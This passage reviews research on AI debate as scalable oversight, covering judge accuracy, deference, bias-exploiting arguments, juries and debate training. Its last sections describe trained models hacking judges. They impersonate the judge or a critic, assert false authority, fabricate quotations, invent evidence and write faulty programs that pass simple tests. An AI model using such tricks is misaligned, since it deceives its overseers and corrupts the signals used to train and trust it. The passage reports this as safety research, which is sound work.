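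*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports more favourable results from a different design. A proposer solves a problem. A critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The two may then exchange further statements, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The tasks were programming contest problems, olympiad-style mathematics problems, and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

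Accuracy is a misleading score on such tasks. If the proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and the judge that approves everything scores 0.38. The table compares judges that see the solution alone, the solution and the proposer's defense of it (consultancy), the solution and one critique, or the full debate.

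| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
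| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate improved on consultancy in five of the eight rows, by the researchers' count. In one of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, the proposer's defence of its own solutions had lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only brought it back to 0.746. Compared with a judge that sees only the solution, debate was better by about 0.05 or more in four rows, all with the more capable pairs of models. It was worse for the smallest judge on mathematics.

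Where debate helped on code and logic, it mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful cases, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often. Approving wrong solutions is the more important error to reduce in training, because it rewards the reasoning that led to them. On code, the researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second consultant, so that two consultants solved and defended the problem independently. This used more computing power, but the judge did no better than in debate.

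On these tasks, a critic can raise objections that the judge can check, even if the judge could not have found them. If a program is supposed to find the longest run of equal numbers in a list, the critic can name a list on which it gives the wrong result, and the judge can trace the program through that list. On a grid puzzle, the critic can point to an example that the proposer's rule gets wrong. It also helps that nobody disputes what a program's output proves, so the critic, proposer and judge share a standard of evidence from the start, unlike the physician and her AI system. None of these experiments included a judge who understood the objection and denied that it counted.

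Julian Michael pointed out, in a comment on the results, that macro-F1 gives higher scores to a judge that approves and rejects about equally often. Consultancy makes judges approve too often, so debate might have scored higher even if the judges in both were guessing. The researchers recalculated the results with a measure that is zero for any guesser, and all five of debate's gains over consultancy remained. The gains in plain accuracy were about 11 percentage points on logic with either pair of models, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics. The gain on code also depended on the judge's instructions. In macro-F1, it was 14 points with the main prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one.

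Michael's other objection is harder to answer. The critic in this design is free to agree and gains nothing from deceiving the judge, so he thought the design amounted to a grader with some extra structure. Researchers want scalable oversight for AI systems that may be trying to mislead, which requires a test with opponents. Elasky and his co-authors accept that their debates are not adversarial, and plan to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial debate. Their results do show that an honest second opinion can help a weaker judge on problems she can see in full, though a critic who wanted her to be wrong might have a very different effect.

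### Checking the critic or taking its word

A model is usually better at telling whether a solution is right than at finding one. This was true of the debater in all five pairings of models and tasks in the original paper. Alone, these models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, and as critics they labelled 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Many proposals for scalable oversight rely on this difference, so one might expect debate to help wherever the difference is large.

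That prediction failed, because the two pairs that gained nothing, gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models on code, also had large differences of this kind. The gains instead tracked the difference between the critic's score and the score of a judge that sees only the solution. The critic was ahead by 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models and slightly behind for gpt-oss. A critic that can't classify solutions better than the judge has little useful information to give it. The pattern rests on five cases, and the researchers present it as a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law. A developer could still apply it with little effort by comparing critic and judge on problems with known answers before relying on debate.

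The judges also differed in how they used the critique. Researchers applied a questionnaire to the judges' responses to find out, among other things, whether the judge had worked anything out for itself, and reported the results for correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges did some of their own checking in 78% to 100% of these verdicts, whichever format they saw. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of them without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The small Qwen judge's rate fell from over 60% without a critic to between 25% and 53% with one. These two judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarised what each side had said before giving a verdict.

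The data show both rational persuasion and deference, since some judges ran the critic's counterexample and others merely noted that the critic disagreed. They do not clearly show that debate helped because the successful judges checked the critiques. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended within about three points of the critic's own, which would happen if judges checked every critique and found it sound, or if they adopted the critic's opinion.

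Cases where the critic was wrong can help show whether the judge is evaluating the arguments or just agreeing with the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, it fell from 0.903 to 0.564. Some drop is expected, because problems that a critic gets wrong tend to be hard for everyone. A judge from the same family of models as the critic may also share its blind spots. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like judging is probably "just rubber stamping", even though they prompted the judge to solve the problem independently and treat both sides critically.

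Following a critic without checking its objection still makes the judge more accurate if the critic is the better of the two, just as the physician might do well to defer to a system with a good record. But the researchers knew that the critic was better because they had the right answers, so the gains are limited evidence about harder questions, where nobody has them. On those questions, a judge has some protection against a bad critic only if they check its objection.

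### Whether the argument needs more than one objection

In the 2018 complexity result, debate's power comes from the number of exchanges, but the experiments show almost no sign of this. In the successful pairings on code and logic, a judge who saw the solution and one critique agreed with a judge of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On mathematics, two of the three judges scored lower after the full debate than after one critique.

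The results on stories were similar. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much less accurate as the debate went on, apparently because it lost track of the arguments. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy either. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. The results may differ in training. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that an extra reply from the first debater helped more when the judge was weak.

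One explanation is that these questions did not need many exchanges. Once a critic has named an input that breaks a program, or a debater has quoted the sentence that answers the question, the debaters may have little to add, and another round mostly gives the losing side a chance to confuse the judge. By contrast, a debate over a count of primes took about twenty rounds because no single objection would settle it.

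The format may also have limited what judges gained. In all these experiments the debaters wrote whatever they liked within a word limit, and the judge ruled on the transcript as a whole. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies debates of this kind. Khan and colleagues say the original proposal was stricter than what they tested. In a free-form debate, no rule stops a debater from ignoring the best objection, and a second or third round helps little if the argument does not get narrower.

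## Judges' prior beliefs, biases and shared errors

In the experiments on stories, mathematics and code, judges had few opinions before the debate began, and nobody disputed what a quotation or a failed program proved. The physician, however, starts with an opinion about the kidney drug and a rule for what may change it. The experiments closest to her case use judges who already hold beliefs about the topic, often false ones.

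### Sceptical and mainstream judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people on their beliefs about Covid-19 and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on matters such as vaccines and masks and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly assigned side, and then answered again. The AIs could cite sources, and judges could question them. The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after.

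| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by about 15 percentage points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptical ones, though only the first difference is statistically significant. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy misled them more. When the AI consultant argued for the right answer, 86% of mainstream verdicts and 82% of sceptical ones were correct. When it argued for the wrong answer, 29% and 47% were correct.

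As in earlier experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes debate look better by comparison. Across both groups, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they placed the same trust in a consultant that chose its own answers, it would need to be right only about 70% of the time for judges to be as accurate as they were with debate. In the published version of the study, which added claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues put debate's overall advantage over consultancy at 4 to 10 percentage points.

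The experiment is a weaker test of differing standards of evidence than it appears. The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so general scepticism about the pandemic had little to do with whether a person was right about cloth masks. The researchers also chose judges by what they believed, not by what they would accept as evidence. One sceptic may distrust medical journals altogether, while another trusts them but has not read the relevant article. A debater who cites the article would find the second much easier to persuade.

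### A mistaken belief about a whole field

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by Carro, Mester and colleagues in October 2026, ties each specific question more closely to a general belief. The questions concern ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. A participant first chooses between two general statements, for example that people have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have never managed to build a reliable one. She then chooses between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into such flights and gave up because they were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second.

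Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific statements in three short rounds, and the participant chose again. Other participants had a consultant instead. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one debate or consultancy.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It went from 61.7% to 70.2% for those whose general belief was right, and from 20.0% to 44.4% for those whose general belief was wrong. The second group gained more but was still wrong more often than right, and both groups were too small for their changes to be statistically significant. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

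The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. Two other groups of participants read the same kind of debates and gave their verdicts before discussing them with anyone, and they gained 11.0 and 3.8 points. All 324 participants together went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points.

Debate and consultancy differed more clearly in how often people changed their minds. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer and judged a debate alone, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Of the 38 who began with the right answer, 4 (11%) abandoned it. In consultancy, the corresponding rates were 41% and 44%, so people were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, as one would expect if they simply tended to believe the consultant.

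### New facts or a new standard

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to other questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one from the same field. For example, a participant might read about American flight policy and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second after it. The whole rise came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy went from 31% to 48%. Accuracy among the others went from 73% to 71%.

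The test was too small to show whether the benefit transfers. The researchers think it does, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the question they had read about. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two conditions could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

Even a clear transfer would not mean that a judge had changed her standard of evidence. In the debate on flight policy, one debater mentions that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who believes this learns that supersonic airliners existed, and can work out the likely answer about the accident. Her beliefs about aircraft have changed, but she probably already thought that a named airliner with a date of first service was good evidence. The Covid-19 results have a similar explanation. Sceptical and mainstream judges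 gained equally from arguments that cited the same kinds of sources, as they would if they shared most of their standards and lacked some facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information.

If a debate had changed the physician's standard so that she gave unexplained patterns more weight, she should also raise her estimate for any other drug with a similar pattern, without a new debate. Researchers could test this by asking people how much weight they give to some type of evidence, holding a debate that depends on it, and then presenting the same type of evidence on an unrelated subject. Neither experiment did this. Both are good evidence that debate can correct the false beliefs of people who accept the kind of evidence the debaters offer, but the physician does not accept it.

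### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges weaker than the debaters. Among the larger models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did.

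The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. The results may therefore depend more on how each model resolved that conflict than on how it weighed the arguments.

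Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. GPT-4o judges playing the human participants, with their backgrounds and opinions, were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. But a model playing a sceptic still has what it learned about Covid-19 in training, so its correct verdicts are weak evidence of how a real sceptic would respond. Newer models may also judge better than any of those tested.

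### Arguments written to exploit biases

The debaters in these experiments were told to argue their side, but nobody told them to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested arguments designed to do so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their debates, one AI accused the real culprit in a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers had an AI rewrite one side's arguments to exploit one of four known biases: giving too much weight to what one hears first, preferring longer arguments, overlooking faulty reasoning, and being impressed by technical language. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and decided who was guilty.

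Rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. The combined effect is fairly well supported, but the experiment cannot show which biases produced it.

Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. They first showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the rewritten side and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect is therefore probably larger than such rewriting would produce in an average debate. It may be closer to what a debater could achieve by first testing its arguments on simulated judges, which a capable AI might well do.

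Suppose judges are normally right in 70% of debates, about the rate in the Covid-19 experiment. A verdict for Alice then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30, or 2.3. If only lying debaters used these techniques, a shift of this size would reduce the judges' accuracy to 61.4% and the ratio to 1.6. If both sides used them, the effects might largely cancel out, because in the experiment the techniques helped whichever side had them. But training would then be teaching honest debaters to manipulate the judge.

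Other results from the study are suggestive but hard to interpret:

- Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. This looks like a large effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the comparison is really between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.
- The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. The researchers asked about it only after the verdict, however, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.
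- Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the rest 46%.

The results for the two speaking orders together imply that judges were right only about 52% of the time, although the researchers had made the cases hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections, as some legal scholars have proposed for courts, but they have not yet tested this on debates.

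### Looking for mistakes in an answer one already believes

A judge can also go wrong when nobody is trying to mislead her. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online.

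GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants answered 73% to 74% correctly after their research. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The lists did not help overall, perhaps because too few of the questions were useful. Experts thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

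Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. This is weak evidence that the AI was right, as is an argument's survival against a poor opponent. If 20 minutes of research would expose only one wrong answer in ten, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favor of the answer being correct.

In a 2022 test of human oversight, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI did better on difficult questions than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people did best when they had not consulted the AI, and that longer conversations went with more wrong answers. They think the participants may have succeeded simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the AI's answer when they didn't.

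This habit works only while the person knows things the AI does not. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four choices each. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses the rest, so she expects to get 55 right. An AI gets 70% right, both among the questions she knows and among the others. If she answers her 40 and accepts the AI's answers to the other 60, she gets 40 + 42 = 82. If a better AI gets 95 right, including all 40 that she knows, she also gets 95. She catches none of its five mistakes because they are all on questions she can't answer herself.

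In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, an AI alone got 75% of the questions right, and people who could talk to it got 69%. People who also read one AI-written argument for each answer, a very short form of debate, got 73%. The arguments may have helped, but these people still did no better than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every oversight method with this kind of deference. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading AI model in which a method had beaten open consultancy. The experiments on Covid-19 and on scientific developments didn't make a comparison with open consultancy, because their consultants had to argue for assigned answers.

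### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Many of these errors are systematic, meaning they push verdicts in the same direction whenever a question has certain features. Asking the same person again does not average out such errors, and debaters who know about them can choose arguments that trigger them. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI and argue that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how people make these judgments. Systematic errors are especially damaging to the protocols with proofs, where the outcome may depend on a person's answer to a single small question.

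Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way for such protocols to tolerate some of these errors. He assumes that a person answers at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. To represent these errors, Bob chooses a rule before the debate that marks up to a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes. In equilibrium, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

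Bob cannot write down a rule covering every possible question, so Irving suggests using a copy of Bob made before the debate begins. The copy decides whether to reject each question without remembering the others. The judge tests it on sample questions to check that it does not reject too many. The copy would have to anticipate most of the debate, and Irving thinks this could be very hard.

The proposal also has to specify which questions ε is a fraction of. If they are the questions people ordinarily answer, Bob could defeat Alice even if she is right. Her whole case may depend on 99 papers about one statistical assumption, and questions about those papers are such a small share of the total that Bob could mark all of them. The forum user Wei Dai raised this worry with an example from computing. Suppose a device can tell whether any given program will ever stop running, and the debate is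 about one program. Bob could falsify every answer relevant to that program and stay well within his limit.

Alternatively, ε could be a fraction of the questions that trained debaters put to people. The limit would then protect Alice better, because marking everything relevant to her case would use up more of what the limit allows Bob. But Irving warns that training could lead debaters to ask very strange questions, and people who are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions might be wrong about most of those.

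Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε without a list of right answers to check people's answers against. Irving suggested two methods. Researchers could sometimes give the same questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, and see how often the answers change. Or they could raise ε until the AI can no longer make progress on the task, then lower it a little, which Irving said "isn't amazing". The second method finds the largest ε at which the AI can still make progress, which may be far below the rate at which people are wrong. The first is better but finds only the errors that more effort would correct. For example, a large team of physicians who all require a mechanism would confirm the original physician's answers, and the estimate of ε would be close to zero.

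### Juries

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes replacing the single judge with a jury as another partial remedy. A debater can exploit one judge's blind spots, but a trick that works on one juror may not work on the others. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can make the result worse.

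Suppose three jurors decide by majority, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

Now suppose the jurors share a blind spot that covers a quarter of all questions. Each is right 40% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, which is still 70% overall. On questions in the blind spot, a majority of three jurors is right only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of the time. It is right 89.6% of the time on the others and 76.0% overall, so the jury still seems clearly better than a single judge. But if a debater can steer every dispute into the blind spot, a single judge would be right 40% of the time, a jury of three 35%, and a jury of 101 about 2%.

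Carro and colleagues have some evidence of both effects. They sorted 216 people who had judged debates separately into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority verdict. These majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% after it when each vote was weighted by the person's confidence. Across all 324 people, individuals were right 58.6% of the time after debates. If three judges with that accuracy voted independently, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time. That is very close to the observed 62.5%, although with only 72 groups the match could easily be luck.

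Taking the majority vote of three judges improved accuracy only when most of them had started with the correct general belief. In those groups, the majority was right after 83.3% of debates, compared with 70.2% for individuals who had started with that belief. When at least two of the three had started with the false belief, the majority was right after 41.7% of debates, slightly less than the 44.1% for individuals who had started with it.

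When jurors discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. They apparently took each other's agreement as evidence that they were right.

AI jurors share many mistakes, particularly when they are copies of one model. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, formed all ten possible three-member juries from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Carro and colleagues found that discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. Jurors in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones. Requiring three copies to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. With seven jurors drawn from different models and given different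 backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and jurors in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so it is unclear which helped.

These results support having jurors vote separately rather than forcing them to agree, and choosing jurors who are likely to make different mistakes. Choosing such jurors for the kidney drug would be difficult, because three physicians with the same training would probably all distrust a pattern with no known mechanism. A jury of two physicians and a statistician would be more varied, but the physicians could still outvote the statistician. Adding two more statisticians could reverse the verdict without any new evidence about the drug.

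## Training debaters to convince a judge

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the debaters were fixed models, so a verdict did not change how they argued the next time. When verdicts serve as rewards in training, the kinds of argument that win become more common, whether or not they won on their merits. For example, a judge might approve any solution that ends with the words "The judge is convinced." If one solution in a thousand ends that way, this weakness hardly affects the judge's accuracy, and an experimenter may never notice it. But training rewards those solutions even when they are wrong, and before long most solutions may end with the phrase. A judge who is right 90% of the time about fixed debaters could be right much less often about trained ones.

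Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Whether the opposing debater can prevent it depends on what both debaters learn in training, which proofs about debate mostly don't address. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, because a developer has to teach a model to answer questions whose answers nobody can check, and then find out whether it has learned to.

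### From misled evaluators to trained debaters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to check a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the training than before, although hardly any more of it was correct. The share of wrong answers about stories that they accepted rose from 41–47% to 65–70%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people usually tried.

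*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argues that much of this effect may come from faults in the set-up. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but in training the model was given only the first 482, and the program that scored its answers was given none of the story. The model therefore often lacked the information to answer correctly, and the scorer could not have caught an invention. When the critics supplied the missing text and used a newer model in one of the three set-ups, accuracy rose along with the reward, though they did not repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that shortened texts are common in practice and that people in a hurry can't check long ones either. The original figures are poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but they illustrate what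 a model may learn when its grader cannot check the facts.

Training debaters took several attempts. In 2023, Anthropic reported training its model Claude 2 to argue both sides of questions about stories hidden from the judge. Each side gave one speech without seeing the other's. The speeches became more convincing, and a judge trained alongside the debaters, using the right answers, improved from 73.1% to 77.7% accuracy. But stronger debaters did not clearly make a given judge more accurate. The NYU Alignment Research Group, also using debates of one speech each, did find that judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. It found the same link in double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants, one for each answer, who never respond to each other. Debating an opponent therefore added nothing, as would be expected when neither side can reply.

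The group then gave each debater a second speech to answer the first. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model wrote pairs of speeches for each side of a question, and training pushed it towards whichever speech left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts, partly because before that training it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy, even when it read two consultants' arguments side by side.

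This was the first good evidence that rewarding debaters for winning can help a judge. But the researchers assigned the sides, so half the speeches had to defend a false answer. The experiment could show that the judge got better at choosing between two answers, but not that the model had learned to give better answers of its own.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested training debaters to convince a judge, using competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, the generator, solves a problem, and Bob, the critic, reads her solution and writes a short critique. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so every training update changes both, and about half of the training examples come from each role. Both can reason at length in private, but the judge sees only the solution and the critique. The judge then votes eight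 times on whether Alice's final answer is right, and the two debaters split the reward in proportion to the votes.

The judge is a smaller model that stays fixed during training. On its own, it solves 66.7% of the test problems. The model playing Alice and Bob starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it. Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of AI to supervise the next. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them. In the main baseline, Alice trains alone and the judge votes on her solution without a critique.

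Accuracy on problems held back from training peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate's small gain over the baseline closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is too confident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

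The more important difference came after Alice's accuracy peaked. In the baseline, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues could locate the peaks because they had the answers. On a question nobody can check, a developer sees only the reward, so in the baseline the model would have seemed to be still improving. With debate, training for too long would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

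The judge's verdicts explain the difference. The researchers measured them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge approves TP right solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN right ones, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems correctly, and the judge approves 63 of those solutions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, giving a coefficient of 0.69. Alice then learns to sound more authoritative without getting better at mathematics, and the judge approves 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. Approvals rise from 69 to 92, but the coefficient falls to 0.29. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily, but it remained stable for much longer with debate, so Alice continued to earn more reward by being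 right.

When trained without a critic, Alice learned to trick the judge. She added comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, wrote with false authority, or declared the problem flawed. She impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When trained with a critic, Alice largely avoided these tricks, though she still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The researchers don't know exactly how the critic prevented the other tricks.

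Such tricks are dangerous partly because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the baseline started hacking sooner, and skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Other remedies also failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

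#### Weaker judges and longer debates

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. With this judge, one critique slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further, bringing accuracy almost up to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, since one critique had already kept the verdicts reliable.

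These results support the idea that a judge who is less capable alone needs more exchanges. But the exchanges were often bad. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and Alice answered in bold type and capitals. The judge focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, perhaps because each side's bluster partly cancelled out the other's.

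#### The critic's advantage

Debate worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary experiments without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, their length impressed the judge, and Bob won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to Alice's finished solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive whatever he says. The researchers expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters.

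A word limit is crude because it also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly, and many errors outside competition mathematics take more than 150 words to explain. In the kidney drug debate, he would have to show from half a million records that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. If he could state only the accusation, the physician might believe it because she already suspected it.

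Bob also became less honest during training. In most runs, his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and said that misleading the judge counted as a failure. He often conceded at first but rarely did so by the end, because his reward was always higher when Alice lost. Kenton and colleagues accept this. They keep only Alice's first answer once training is over, and they compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. That can make sense if the aim is to train Alice to give right answers. But a physician using the finished system would read no debate. She would have only an answer and a reason to trust the training behind it, so accepting the answer would be a form of deference.

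In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. When they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic to learn from. In the bridge example, the chance of defeating a false claim depended on Bob finding the flaw and the judge recognising it. Bob's slow progress suggests that getting the judge to recognise the flaw was the harder step here, and a more capable Bob may not help much with that.

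### Better answers from a worse judge

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also trained one model, Qwen3-30B, as both solver and critic on competition mathematics. Its judges included the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of the debaters' starting model. With the small judge, the solver ended up more accurate than one trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. More troublingly, in the longer version of the debate, the small judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps because it began rejecting correct solutions.

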